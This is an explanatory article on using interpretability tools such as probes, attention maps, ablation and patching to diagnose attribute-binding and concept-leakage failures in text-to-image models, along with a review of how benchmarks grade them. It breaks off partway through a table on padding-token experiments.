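# Using interpretability tools to explain unexpected concept combinations in generative models

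## How a text-to-image model turns a prompt into a picture

Text-to-image models are neural networks that generate a picture from a written description, the prompt. Compositional prompts specify how several concepts combine, as in "a red cube and a blue sphere". Models make characteristic mistakes with these prompts: an object goes missing, a colour lands on the wrong object, or a word takes on a sense that the rest of the prompt should have ruled out. Researchers have begun to use tools from interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, to find where these mistakes arise. Each tool examines or alters one part of the model, so it helps to know what happens between the prompt and the picture.

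Most open image generators have three parts. *ImageTTS* (2026) lists them for the smaller version of FLUX.2 klein, a compact model from Black Forest Labs. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. An image model with 3.9 billion parameters then turns random noise, step by step, into a compressed grid of numbers called the latent, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) converts the latent into pixels. The image model works on the latent because full-size pictures would take too much computation.

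Some generators have no such denoising stage. Nvidia released the weights of one, Nemotron-Labs-Image, on November 25, 2026. According to *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, the model generates visual tokens one after another, much as a language model generates text, and a decoder turns them into a picture. Nearly all the interpretability evidence on compositional prompts concerns denoising models, especially the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families.

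### From words to vectors

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually get one token each, so "a red cube and a blue sphere" becomes about seven tokens, plus special markers. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that instead splits any text in quotation marks into single characters, which helps it draw lettering.

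The text encoder gives each token a vector, then updates it over many layers using information from the other tokens. By the last layer, the vector at "cube" can encode that the cube is red. This process lets the encoder give "bat" a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about baseball, but it can also wrongly add "red" to the vector at "sphere".

Three kinds of encoder are in common use. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions. Google trained T5 to fill gaps in text. Newer generators use a general language model, or the language part of a model that also takes images as input. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) lists the encoders of the older generators. The information on the newer ones comes from Hugging Face's *Flux2*, a documentation page for the Diffusers software library,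 and from *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026).

| Image model | Text encoder | Which tokens a token can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | CLIP | itself and earlier ones |
| SDXL | two CLIP encoders | itself and earlier ones |
| PixArt-α | T5 | all |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | two CLIP encoders and T5 | earlier ones in CLIP, all in T5 |
| FLUX.1 | T5, plus one summary vector from CLIP | all in T5 |
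| FLUX.2 dev | Mistral 3 | itself and earlier ones |
| FLUX.2 klein | Qwen3 | itself and earlier ones |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | itself and earlier ones |

The last column matters for diagnosis. CLIP's text encoder and ordinary language models are causal, so each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In a causal encoder, the vector at "sphere" can contain red, cube and blue. The vector at "cube" can contain red but nothing about the sphere, because "blue" and "sphere" come later. With T5, either vector can contain information from the whole prompt. FLUX.2 klein's encoder is causal, so if the model makes the cube blue, the vector at "cube" did not supply the color. Another vector could have. For example, any marker after the last word has access to the whole prompt, and the image model can draw on that marker too.

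Some of the text tokens don't come from what the user typed. FLUX.2 dev places the prompt inside a chat template, the fixed wording that surrounds a message in a language model's input, and passes the whole sequence to the image model, as *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) documents. Qwen-Image also uses a template but discards the first 34 tokens after encoding. Some services also have a language model rewrite the prompt first. Black Forest Labs offers this "prompt upsampling" in its paid interface for the newer model it announced in October in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). Anyone investigating a failure should switch it off, or at least record the rewritten prompt, because that is the text the encoder receives.

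FLUX.2 klein takes vectors from layers 9, 18 and 27 of its text encoder, Qwen3, and joins the three into one long vector per token. FLUX.2 dev does the same with layers 10, 20 and 30 of Mistral 3. A test on the encoder's final layer alone would therefore miss what the image model receives. *SeFi-Image* (2026), which follows the same design, justifies using a language model as the encoder by its grasp of multi-object relationships, counting and spatial reasoning. This is a reason to expect better binding (the assignment of each attribute to the right object), but it doesn't show that the image model uses the information in the encoder's vectors. FLUX.2 klein's encoder also stays frozen while the image model trains, so the image model has to learn to use vectors from a text model that was never trained to support image generation.

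### From noise to picture

Generation starts from a latent filled with random numbers. A seed fixes those numbers, so the same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture. The Diffusers library also lets a user supply the starting noise directly and reuse it with different prompts. If nothing else changes, any difference between the pictures comes from the prompt.

The image model then removes the noise over a series of denoising steps. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, set out the version that recent models use, called flow matching. Let $x_0$ be a clean latent and $x_1$ pure noise. A partly noisy latent is a mixture of the two:

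$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here $t$ runs from 1 (all noise) down to 0 (no noise). In training, the network learns to estimate the difference $x_1 - x_0$, called the velocity, from the noisy latent and the prompt. Each step subtracts a little of this estimate $v$:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} \approx x_t - \Delta t \cdot v$$

Covering all the remaining distance in a single step gives the model's current estimate of the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0 \approx x_t - t \cdot v$. Suppose one number in the latent began as noise at −1 and should end at 2. Halfway through, it is 0.5 and the correct velocity is −3, so the estimate is 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2. The estimate is useful for diagnosis because anyone can decode it at any step to see where the picture is heading.

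The early steps form the objects and their rough positions, while the late steps mostly determine fine detail. An object that is absent from the early estimates has fewer chances to appear later.

The number of steps varies between versions of the same model. FLUX.2 klein takes 50 in its base version and 4 in its distilled version, which was trained to get from noise to an image in fewer, larger steps. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, the announcement of the model, suggests the base version for research. The base version also offers many more points at which to observe or intervene. After the last step, the VAE decodes the latent into pixels. The decoder has no access to the prompt, so a colour is unlikely to move from one object to another at this stage.

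### How image patches draw on words

The prompt affects the picture through attention, an operation that passes information between tokens. The image model divides the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token. For a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens.

Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The query determines what the token collects, the key determines how strongly other tokens match it, and the value is the content it passes on. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ the length of a key, the output is

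$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose $d = 4$ and a patch in the area where the cube is forming has the query (2, 1, 0, 0). The key of "cube" is (2, 0, 0, 0), the key of "sphere" is (0, 2, 0, 0), and we ignore all other tokens. The dot products of the query with the two keys are 4 and 2, and dividing by √4 gives 2 and 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the weights are 0.73 for "cube" and 0.27 for "sphere". Suppose also that each value has two numbers, the first for red and the second for blue, with (1, 0) at "cube" and (0, 1) at "sphere". The patch then receives (0.73, 0.27), which is mostly red with a fair amount of blue. Doubling the query would sharpen the weights to 0.88 and 0.12.

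Real models run many such operations side by side, each in its own attention head. FLUX.1 has 1,368 heads, so a run of 30 steps computes 41,040 attention matrices for one picture. Any published heat map is an average over these matrices or a selection from them.

Image models differ in which tokens can take information from which others. The U-Net, the convolutional design behind Stable Diffusion 1 and SDXL, uses cross-attention, in which queries come from the image and keys and values come from the text. PixArt-α replaced the U-Net with a transformer but kept cross-attention. In both designs, information flows only from the text to the image, so every cross-attention layer uses the same text encoder vectors at every denoising step.

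Stable Diffusion 3, the FLUX models and Qwen-Image use joint attention instead. Their design, the multimodal diffusion transformer or MM-DiT, puts text and image tokens into one sequence, and all of them can attend to all the others. Shin and colleagues split the resulting attention matrix into four blocks:

| | Keys from image tokens | Keys from text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from image tokens | patches influence patches | words influence the picture |
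| Queries from text tokens | the picture influences the words' vectors | words influence words |

The lower row has no counterpart in a U-Net. Because of it, the vector at "cube" changes from layer to layer and picks up information about the picture so far. The next denoising step starts again from the encoder's original vectors, so these changes carry over only through their effect on the latent. In an MM-DiT, "the vector at 'cube'" is therefore ambiguous unless a diagnosis specifies the layer and the step.

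Attention weights in cross-attention and joint attention aren't directly comparable. In cross-attention, the weights a patch gives to the text sum to 1, whereas in joint attention the text shares that total with thousands of patches. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* found that, in FLUX.2, the chat template receives about 22% of a patch's attention and the words of the prompt about 1.6%. Papers also label the same block of attention weights differently. Shin and colleagues call the upper-right block "T2I" because information flows from text to image, whereas *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* calls it "I2T" because image tokens attend to text.

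FLUX.1 has two routes for text. *NanoFLUX* (2026) describes how the T5 vectors enter joint attention. In the second, smaller route, a CLIP summary vector directly adjusts the layers of the image model. An experiment that edits only the T5 vectors leaves the CLIP route untouched. This may not matter much, since the developers of LongCat-Image removed the equivalent route from their FLUX-like model and saw almost no loss.

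### Guidance

Left to itself, an image model often follows the prompt only loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt, $v_c$, and one with an empty prompt, $v_\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$v = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_c - v_\varnothing)$$

With $w = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary prediction. With $w = 4$, the default for the base version of FLUX.2 klein, it multiplies the difference by four. Hugging Face notes that higher values bring the picture closer to the prompt but usually lower its quality. The difference depends on how the image model has interpreted the whole prompt, so if the model has attached blue to the cube, guidance can amplify that too.

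Some models skip the second prediction. FLUX.1 dev was trained to imitate the guided output of a larger model and takes the guidance scale as an ordinary input, so its usual setting of 3.5 isn't equivalent to the 7.0 of Stable Diffusion 3.5. In the distilled FLUX.2 klein, the scale has no effect. Research papers are not always clear about this. For example, *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* describes FLUX.2 klein as running without classifier-free guidance but lists a guidance value of 4.0. The difference matters for experiments on text vectors because, in models that make both predictions, changing the prompt's vectors directly affects only one of them.

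### What the tools can establish

A vector may contain information that no later part of the model uses. For example, the vector at "cube" might encode "red" while the image model takes its colours from somewhere else. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) therefore separates passive diagnosis, which maps what a model's vectors encode, from causal intervention, which changes something inside the model and observes the effect.

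A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors, such as whether the cube in the prompt is red or blue. If it succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain that information in a form a simple classifier can extract. If a linear probe fails, that is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it may be encoded nonlinearly.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Ideally each feature has one recognisable meaning, such as "red" or "round". The list of active features describes what is present in the vector, and the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what to search for, unlike with a probe. Researchers can only tell whether the model uses a feature by switching it on or off and generating the picture again.

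An attention map is a heat map over the picture that shows how strongly each image token attends to a given word. It shows where information from the word went, but not what that information was. In the numerical example above, if the value at "sphere" were (0.5, 0.5), already half red, a patch with all its weight on "sphere" would receive the wrong colour even though its map looked correct. Lin and colleagues warn against equating attention with explanation, but grant that attention helps diagnose errors and form hypotheses.

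Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting the output of one attention head to zero. If the sphere then loses its colour, the head mattered in that run. Ablation results are often misread, because a crude removal can push the model into a state that never occurred in training and damage the picture for unrelated reasons, and an unchanged picture may only mean that another head compensated.

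Patching replaces an internal vector with one from another run, or with a neutral one. A researcher might generate an image from "a red cube and a blue sphere", then repeat the run with the same seed but replace the vector at "cube" with the one from "a green cube and a blue sphere". If the cube turns green, the vector carries the colour and the image model uses it. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, at least for that prompt and that place in the model. The Diffusers library accepts ready-made text vectors, so the simplest patching experiments need no change to the model's code.

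A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as passing a colour from an adjective to its noun. Researchers usually find one by ablating or patching many components and then checking that those they kept account for the behaviour. A well-tested circuit supports a claim about how the model uses information, not just that one component matters. In 2025, Lin and colleagues still considered extracting circuits from multimodal models an open problem.

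### Where the combination can go wrong

Suppose the prompt asks for a red cube but the picture shows a blue one. The error may come from the text encoder. With T5, the vector at "cube" could already encode blue as well as red, so the image model would start from an ambiguous description.

The text vectors may also be correct but the attention wrong. Patches in the area of the cube may draw on "blue" or "sphere" instead of "red" and "cube". In an MM-DiT, the text vectors can also pick up the wrong colour inside the image model, because they change there.

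Early denoising is a third possible cause. The starting noise may favour a single large shape, and once the first few steps establish that shape, little room is left for a second object. Both sets of concepts then compete for the same patches. Changing the seed, and so the starting noise, can help identify this case. If the mistake disappears with most other seeds, that suggests the early steps are responsible, although the original seed may only have exposed a weakness in the encoder or in attention.

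All of these depend on training. A model trained on thousands of images of yellow bananas and hardly any of blue ones may draw a yellow banana even when information from the word "blue" reaches the right patches. Tools that examine a single run can locate the step or layer at which yellow overrides blue, but explaining why it does may require examining the training data.

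## Describing and measuring the failure

A diagnosis starts with a description of the failure precise enough for two people to sort the same pictures the same way. "The colours came out wrong" is too vague, because it could mean that the cube is blue and the sphere red, that both are red, or that both are grey against a red wall, and these mistakes may have different causes. "The sphere is red in 30 of 100 pictures" is precise enough, and it also gives later experiments a baseline. A researcher who replaces the vector at "sphere" learns little from the result without knowing how often the sphere is red without the replacement.

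### Kinds of failure

Most failures with compositional prompts fall under one of seven headings.

| Failure | Prompt | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | a red cube and a blue sphere | a red cube and no sphere |
| Attribute swap | a red cube and a blue sphere | a blue cube and a red sphere |
| Attribute spread | a red cube and a blue sphere | a red cube and a red sphere |
| Reversed relation | a red cube on a blue sphere | a blue sphere on a red cube |
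| Wrong word sense | a bat flying over a baseball stadium | a wooden bat in the air |
| Fusion | a cat and a rabbit | one cat with a rabbit's ears |
| Reversion to the usual combination | a white tennis ball | a yellow-green tennis ball |

Names for these failures vary between papers. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) call an exchange of colours "swapping" and use "leakage" for a colour that appears on background objects. "Semantic leakage" is a broader term for any failure in which one part of the prompt changes how an unrelated part comes out. Examples include attribute spread and, if the word "baseball" caused it, the wooden bat.

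Published lists also differ in how finely they divide failures. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) uses 11 codes and reports that *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) has 27 categories. The 11 codes distinguish a missing element from a wrong count, a wrong spatial relation and an attribute on the wrong object. None covers a wrong word sense or reversion, so anyone studying those failures would have to add codes for them.

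One picture can show two failures. If it contains only a blue cube, the sphere is missing and its colour has moved to the cube. Recording only the omission would lose the evidence about colour.

Some apparent failures are valid readings of the prompt. "A red cube and sphere" doesn't make clear whether the sphere is red, so a grey sphere isn't a mistake. Models fill such gaps with defaults, which can differ between versions of a model. *DefaultShift* (2026) measured how models' default colours and backgrounds change when developers speed the models up. Naming the colour in the prompt sharply reduced the change. If a colour matters to the diagnosis, the prompt should state it.

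Contradictory prompts are harder to spot. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked for a white tennis ball striking a racket in *WeGenBench*, a test with 4,000 prompts in Chinese and English. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 drew the usual yellow-green ball. The researchers attribute this to the model's strong prior about tennis balls. The prompt also asks for "yellow felt fibers visible", so the model may have followed that phrase, or the yellow may have spread from it to the whole ball. One picture can't distinguish between these three explanations.

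### Seeds and control prompts

Ten pictures are too few to measure a failure rate. Suppose 3 of 10 seeds fail. The Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a rate from a count, gives the range of underlying rates that fit this result reasonably well. For a share $\hat p$ of failures among $n$ seeds, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

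with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 3 failures in 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 30 in 100, it runs from 22% to 40%. Even with no failures in 10 seeds, the underlying rate could be as high as 28%, so a change that appears to cure the problem in ten pictures may have done very little.

The researcher should choose the seeds before seeing any pictures. Often the investigation starts with one striking picture. Its seed shouldn't count towards the failure rate, because it was picked for having failed. Running a hundred seeds on one prompt measures the failure rate for that prompt only. A claim that the model has trouble with colours in general needs many prompts, and beyond a certain point extra prompts are more useful than extra seeds.

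Control prompts change one element and keep everything else, including the seeds. Suppose the prompt is "a white tennis ball beside a yellow racket", and the ball is yellow in 40 of 100 pictures. That could be attribute spread from the racket or reversion to the usual ball. These controls help to separate the two:

- "A white tennis ball", with no racket. If the ball is still yellow about as often, the racket isn't needed to explain it.
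- "A white tennis ball beside a green racket". If balls turn green, the colour is spreading from the racket.
- "A yellow racket beside a white tennis ball". If the rate changes a lot, word order matters. With a causal text encoder, a rise could mean that the vector at "ball" now picks up the racket's colour.
- "A yellow tennis ball beside a yellow racket". This substitutes the usual colour. If the ball is now missing from many pictures, the model has trouble with the pair of objects, whatever their colours.

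Testing each object alone in a prompt is useful in every investigation. A model that can't draw a vihuela, a small Mexican guitar, will also fail when the prompt gives one to the third of five musicians, but that isn't a failure of combination. Using the same seeds for each prompt lets the researcher compare pictures in pairs, which makes small effects easier to detect.

### How benchmarks grade pictures

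A hundred seeds for each of five prompts make 500 pictures, and a benchmark may involve many thousands, so researchers usually have another model grade them. GenEval, a widely used benchmark, has 553 prompts built from templates. Its six tasks cover a single object, two objects, counting, colours, position and attribute binding (the prompt gives two objects different colours).

GenEval's grader first uses an object detector, trained on the COCO photograph collection, to find the objects in a picture and their outlines. For counting prompts, it counts the detections. For position prompts, it compares the centres of the two objects. For colour, it crops the picture to one object, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose the best match among captions that differ only in the colour word. A picture passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the grader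 on 1,200 images in 2023, it agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between annotators.

That agreement between GenEval's grader and human judges has since broken down. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments of pictures made from GenEval prompts by eight models released over three years. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 44.8% from the grader and 42.5% from people. FLUX.1 dev scored 62.9% and 73.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% and 93.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. One reason is that the grader's object detector was trained on COCO photographs, in which a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. Newer models draw tables in other ways, and the detector labelled one such table a bench.

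The grader failed about 25% of Gemini's pictures, while people failed about 7%. Even if the grader also failed every picture that people failed, roughly 70% of the pictures it failed were correct. A researcher who used the grader to collect failures would therefore mostly be studying the grader's errors rather than Gemini's.

The original GenEval is also saturated, as the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. When Kamath and colleagues used longer, rewritten versions of the prompts, human scores ranged from 94.8% to 96.7% for the four models they class as state of the art, including FLUX.1 dev, released in August 2024. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, reached 0.94 even on the automatic score with FLUX.1 dev as the image model. Over several rounds, a separate vision-language model checked the pictures and then rewrote the prompt or wrote instructions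 for edits.

T2I-CompBench++ covers more kinds of combination, including the binding of colours, textures and shapes, spatial relations in two and three dimensions, other relations such as "holding" and "wearing", counting, and complex prompts. Like GenEval, it uses specialised models for grading. In *Infinity and Beyond*, Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025) ran six image models on this benchmark with four seeds each. Colour scores ranged from 0.407 to 0.827, but scores for relations such as "holding" all fell between 0.308 and 0.316. That category barely separates the models, so it would be a poor way to study reversed relations.

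The same runs show how much seeds can affect a benchmark score. FLUX.1 schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1, scored 0.725 on colour, with a standard deviation of 0.042 between seeds. FLUX.1 dev scored 0.746, which is higher by only half that standard deviation.

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with questions about the picture, an approach that goes back to *TIFA* (2023). In TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into questions and a second model answers them from the picture. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with between 3 and 10 "atoms", which are objects, attributes, relations or counts above one. "Three pink pigs" has 3 atoms. The hardest prompts have 10, such as one asking for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, records the probability that the grading model assigns to the correct answer for each atom.

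*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) combines these probabilities into two scores. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are right, while the geometric mean is a stricter score for the whole prompt because one bad atom lowers it much more. For four atoms with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 0.52. On the whole benchmark, the open model FLUX.2 klein 9B scored 79.1% by the arithmetic mean and 34.2% by the geometric mean.

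According to human raters, the best of the eight models that Kamath and colleagues tested got every atom right on only 35.8% of prompts. A model that got each atom right 90% of the time, independently, would do about the same on the longest prompts, getting all ten atoms right 35% of the time. A low score on long prompts may therefore reflect many small chances of error rather than a special difficulty in combining concepts. Evidence of such a difficulty would be a failure rate higher than the separate error rates predict.

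### Checking the grader

A question-based grader can only find a binding failure if its questions concern the binding. If the prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the picture shows a red sphere and a blue cube, the grader will miss the error if it asks "Is there something red?", because the answer is yes. It has to ask "Is the cube red?" Scores that compare the whole picture with the whole prompt, such as CLIPScore, have a similar weakness. Liang and colleagues describe how CLIPScore still gives a high score when two subjects exchange colours, because everything the prompt mentions is somewhere in the picture.

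Graders are also better at ranking models than at judging single pictures. In WeGenBench, a grader with a checklist of questions ranked 16 models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. When it chose the better of two pictures, it matched the human verdict, which could be a tie, only 66% of the time. Ranking accuracy matters most for a leaderboard, but a diagnosis depends on individual pictures, because the researcher will then examine what happened inside the model when it generated them.

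Compositional prompts seem to cause particular trouble for automatic graders. *UniGenBench++* (2025) sorted 168 disagreements between people and its grader, a Gemini model, by cause, and 53% were compositional or relational. That share suggests where to check first, but it isn't an error rate, since such cases may also be common among the questions. Even colour can be unclear. In *DefaultShift*, three people labelled each of 300 images, and the automatic colour grader matched the majority in 91.2% of the clear cases. Counting the unclear 13% of images as errors lowers that to 79.3%.

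Asking the same grader again doesn't help much. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) found that a single answer to an easy yes-or-no question agreed with people 94.7% of the time, and a majority vote over three answers agreed 95.3% of the time. A different grader is more likely to make different mistakes. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports scores from two graders of different families, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on the same questions. *GenPuzzle* (2026) concludes that an automatic grader is good enough for average scores but not for ambiguous images, so it passes uncertain pictures to people.

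For a single investigation, it is practical for a person to check by hand every picture that the grader failed and a random sample of those it passed. Without the sample, failures that the grader missed would go undiscovered. The person shouldn't know which prompt produced which picture, since someone who expects a yellow ball may see a cream-coloured one as yellow.

### Where models stand in late 2026

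The best models now get most ordinary combinations right. On the WeGenBench prompts that test attribute binding, GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 passed 97% of the checks. The open models FLUX.2 dev, Qwen-Image and GLM-Image scored 93%, 90% and 87%. These scores include every check on those prompts, even those unrelated to binding. They also count individual checks rather than whole pictures. Each prompt has about nine checks, so if the errors were independent, a 97% pass rate would still leave at least one mistake in about a quarter of the pictures.

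Prompts with several subjects remain difficult for all of these models. In another example from Liang and colleagues, the prompt described five mariachi musicians, one with a gold trumpet, one with a white guitar and the others with a violin, a vihuela and a guitarrón. GPT-Image-2 and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 both left out instruments or gave them to the wrong players.

GenOlympiad, from October 2026, shows how far scores fall on prompts chosen to be hard. Its 801 prompts cover nine areas, many of them unrelated to combining concepts, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131. One area is counterfactual prompts, which ask for the opposite of what people would expect, such as a football team celebrating its loss. The strict score counts a picture only if it meets every hard requirement. The table compares four of the models that took both tests:

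| Model | Weights | WeGenBench, attribute binding | GenOlympiad, all prompts | GenOlympiad, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | closed | 97% | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | closed | 97% | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Seedream 4.5 | closed | 95% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| FLUX.2 dev | open | 93% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

Nano Banana Pro was the strongest image model on GenOlympiad, scoring 23.9% overall and 27.8% on counterfactual prompts. OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9% and 23.0%. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 33.0% both overall and on counterfactual prompts. Much of the overall gain came from prompts that require a calculation, which the language model could do in advance. The gain on counterfactual prompts suggests that the image model can draw some of these scenes but doesn't reliably work out from the original wording what to draw.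 GPT-6 Astra, which produced its pictures by writing code, scored higher still, at 40.5% overall, but its pictures were less attractive.

Failures look less severe when the prompts are long descriptions of real photographs. Abdoli and colleagues at Perle tested image generators on the 48 hardest descriptions from a collection of about 7,000. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. The top two lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes, while Ideogram often left out requested elements. Each model made only one picture per prompt, so the 2.5-point gap between the top two means little. The grader was a Gemini model, from the same family as Nano Banana Pro, and it applied criteria that another model had written separately for each picture.

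Rare combinations are a test of their own, because here the model has to overrule what it has learned. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, use the term concept association bias for a model's tendency to tie certain visual attributes so tightly to a concept that the prompt can't override them. They define the extreme case as

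$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x \mid A, b)\,\|\,p(x \mid A)\big) \approx 0$$

Here $A$ is an object, such as the Earth, $b$ is an attribute, such as purple, and $x$ is the noisy latent at some step. The left side measures how much adding the attribute to the prompt changes the distribution of latents. If it is close to zero, "the Earth is a purple planet" gives much the same pictures as a prompt for the Earth alone. A control prompt without the attribute tests for this directly.

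The bias should be strongest for things that exist in only one form. Won and colleagues therefore built OAO-AttackBench, a set of 504 prompts about "one-and-only" objects: the Sun, the Moon and the planets, famous landmarks, and works of art. Each prompt gives an object a shape, material, pattern or style that contradicts its identity, as in "Glass Saturn" or "Knitted Mona Lisa". A grading model estimates the probability that the picture matches the prompt. The average probability was 0.625 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.819 for Nano Banana Pro.

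Nano Banana Pro still makes clear mistakes. Asked for a pentagon-shaped Moon, it drew an arbitrary pentagonal figure instead of a Moon with five sides. Asked for paisley-patterned pyramids, it covered the whole picture in paisley. Won and colleagues treat both as evidence that the bias persists in frontier models. Neither fits the extreme case, because "pentagon" and "paisley" visibly changed the pictures. The model used the words but didn't confine them to the right object, so the paisley picture is an example of attribute spread.

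### Diffusion and autoregressive generators

Generators that don't use denoising might avoid these failures if denoising causes them. Shahabadi and colleagues compared four diffusion models with two sizes of Infinity, an autoregressive model that predicts a picture at increasingly fine scales. Infinity-8B scored 0.824 overall on GenEval and 0.765 on prompts with two coloured objects. FLUX.1 dev scored 0.652 overall and 0.470 on the two-object prompts, and SDXL scored 0.539 and 0.210. Infinity-2B scored 0.680 overall with a sixth of FLUX.1 dev's parameters.

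This is weak evidence that autoregressive generation itself helps. The models differ in training data, size and age, and GenEval's grader underrates FLUX.1 dev by about ten points. Nobody has published the corresponding human score for Infinity, so some of its lead may come from the grader. Other comparisons give conflicting results. Hunyuan 3.0, which Abdoli and colleagues class as autoregressive, finished 19 points behind FLUX.2 in their test, but a version of it scored slightly above FLUX.2 dev on attribute binding in WeGenBench. The Infinity models fail often enough to show that denoising isn't the only source of binding errors.

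The strongest models in these tests are closed. Outside researchers can run control prompts on Nano Banana Pro or GPT-Image-2.5, but they can't read or replace the models' internal vectors. They also can't be sure what text the image model received. Liang and colleagues note that automatic prompt enhancement, which is especially common in closed systems, can add lettering the user never asked for. Researchers therefore do internal analysis on open models such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image, which fail more often and perhaps for different reasons. They can partly check whether the reasons differ by running the same control prompts on both kinds of model. If an open model and a closed one pass and fail the same controls, a shared cause becomes more plausible.

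## Testing whether the text encoder has mixed the concepts

Control prompts can show that one word changes how another is drawn, but not where in the model this happens. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, ran such controls on OpenAI's DALL-E 2, with 12 pictures per prompt. When they asked for a bat flying over a baseball stadium, 11 of the 12 pictures contained both the animal and a wooden bat. "A fish and a gold ingot" gave a golden fish every time, while "a fish and an ingot" never did. Across six such pairs of prompts, the unintended property appeared in 97.2% of pictures, against 15.2% for the controls. Nouns can have this effect as well as adjectives. "A zebra and a street" produced a pedestrian crossing in 10 of 12 pictures, and "a zebra and a gravel street" in none. Across ten pairs of this kind, the effect appeared in an average of 92.5% of pictures,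 against 6.6% for the controls.

The leaking word doesn't have to be in the prompt. Given "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", DALL-E 2 drew construction cranes as well as crane-like birds. Rassin and colleagues took this as a sign that the model converts words into concepts before it draws. They couldn't look inside DALL-E 2, though, and left open whether the text encoder, the image generator or both caused the leak.

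Ambiguous words are much less likely to produce both senses when used without context. Only two of the 17 ambiguous words in that study, "bass" and "date", did so when used alone. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested 171 ambiguous words as one-word prompts in 11 open models, and people judged that about 95% of the pictures did not mix senses. The rest of the prompt therefore seems to matter, so the text encoder, where words first influence each other, is a sensible place to start looking.

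### Generating a picture from one item

The most direct test is to give the image model the vectors for one item and see what it draws. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, use the prompt "a pool by a table", which tends to produce a billiard table. The test uses padding tokens, the filler that brings every prompt up to a fixed length:

1. Encode the whole prompt and save the vector at every token.
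2. Encode a text that consists only of padding tokens. These "clean" padding vectors contain nothing about the prompt.
3. Keep the vectors for the item under test, here "pool", and replace all the others with clean padding vectors.
4. Generate pictures from the result with several seeds.
5. Encode "pool" without the rest of the prompt, generate pictures from that, and compare.

In symbols, let $h_i$ be the vector at position $i$ in the encoded prompt, $p_i$ the clean padding vector at that position, and $S$ the set of positions that belong to the item. The image model receives

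$$\tilde t_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An image generated from only the vector at "pool" shows a billiard table when the prompt is "a pool by a table" and a swimming pool when the prompt is "a pool by a chair". The word and its position are the same in both prompts, so the difference must come from what the encoder added to the word's vector.

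When the full prompt gives the wrong picture, the two sets of test pictures narrow down the cause:

| Item's vectors from the full prompt | Item encoded alone | Likely explanation |
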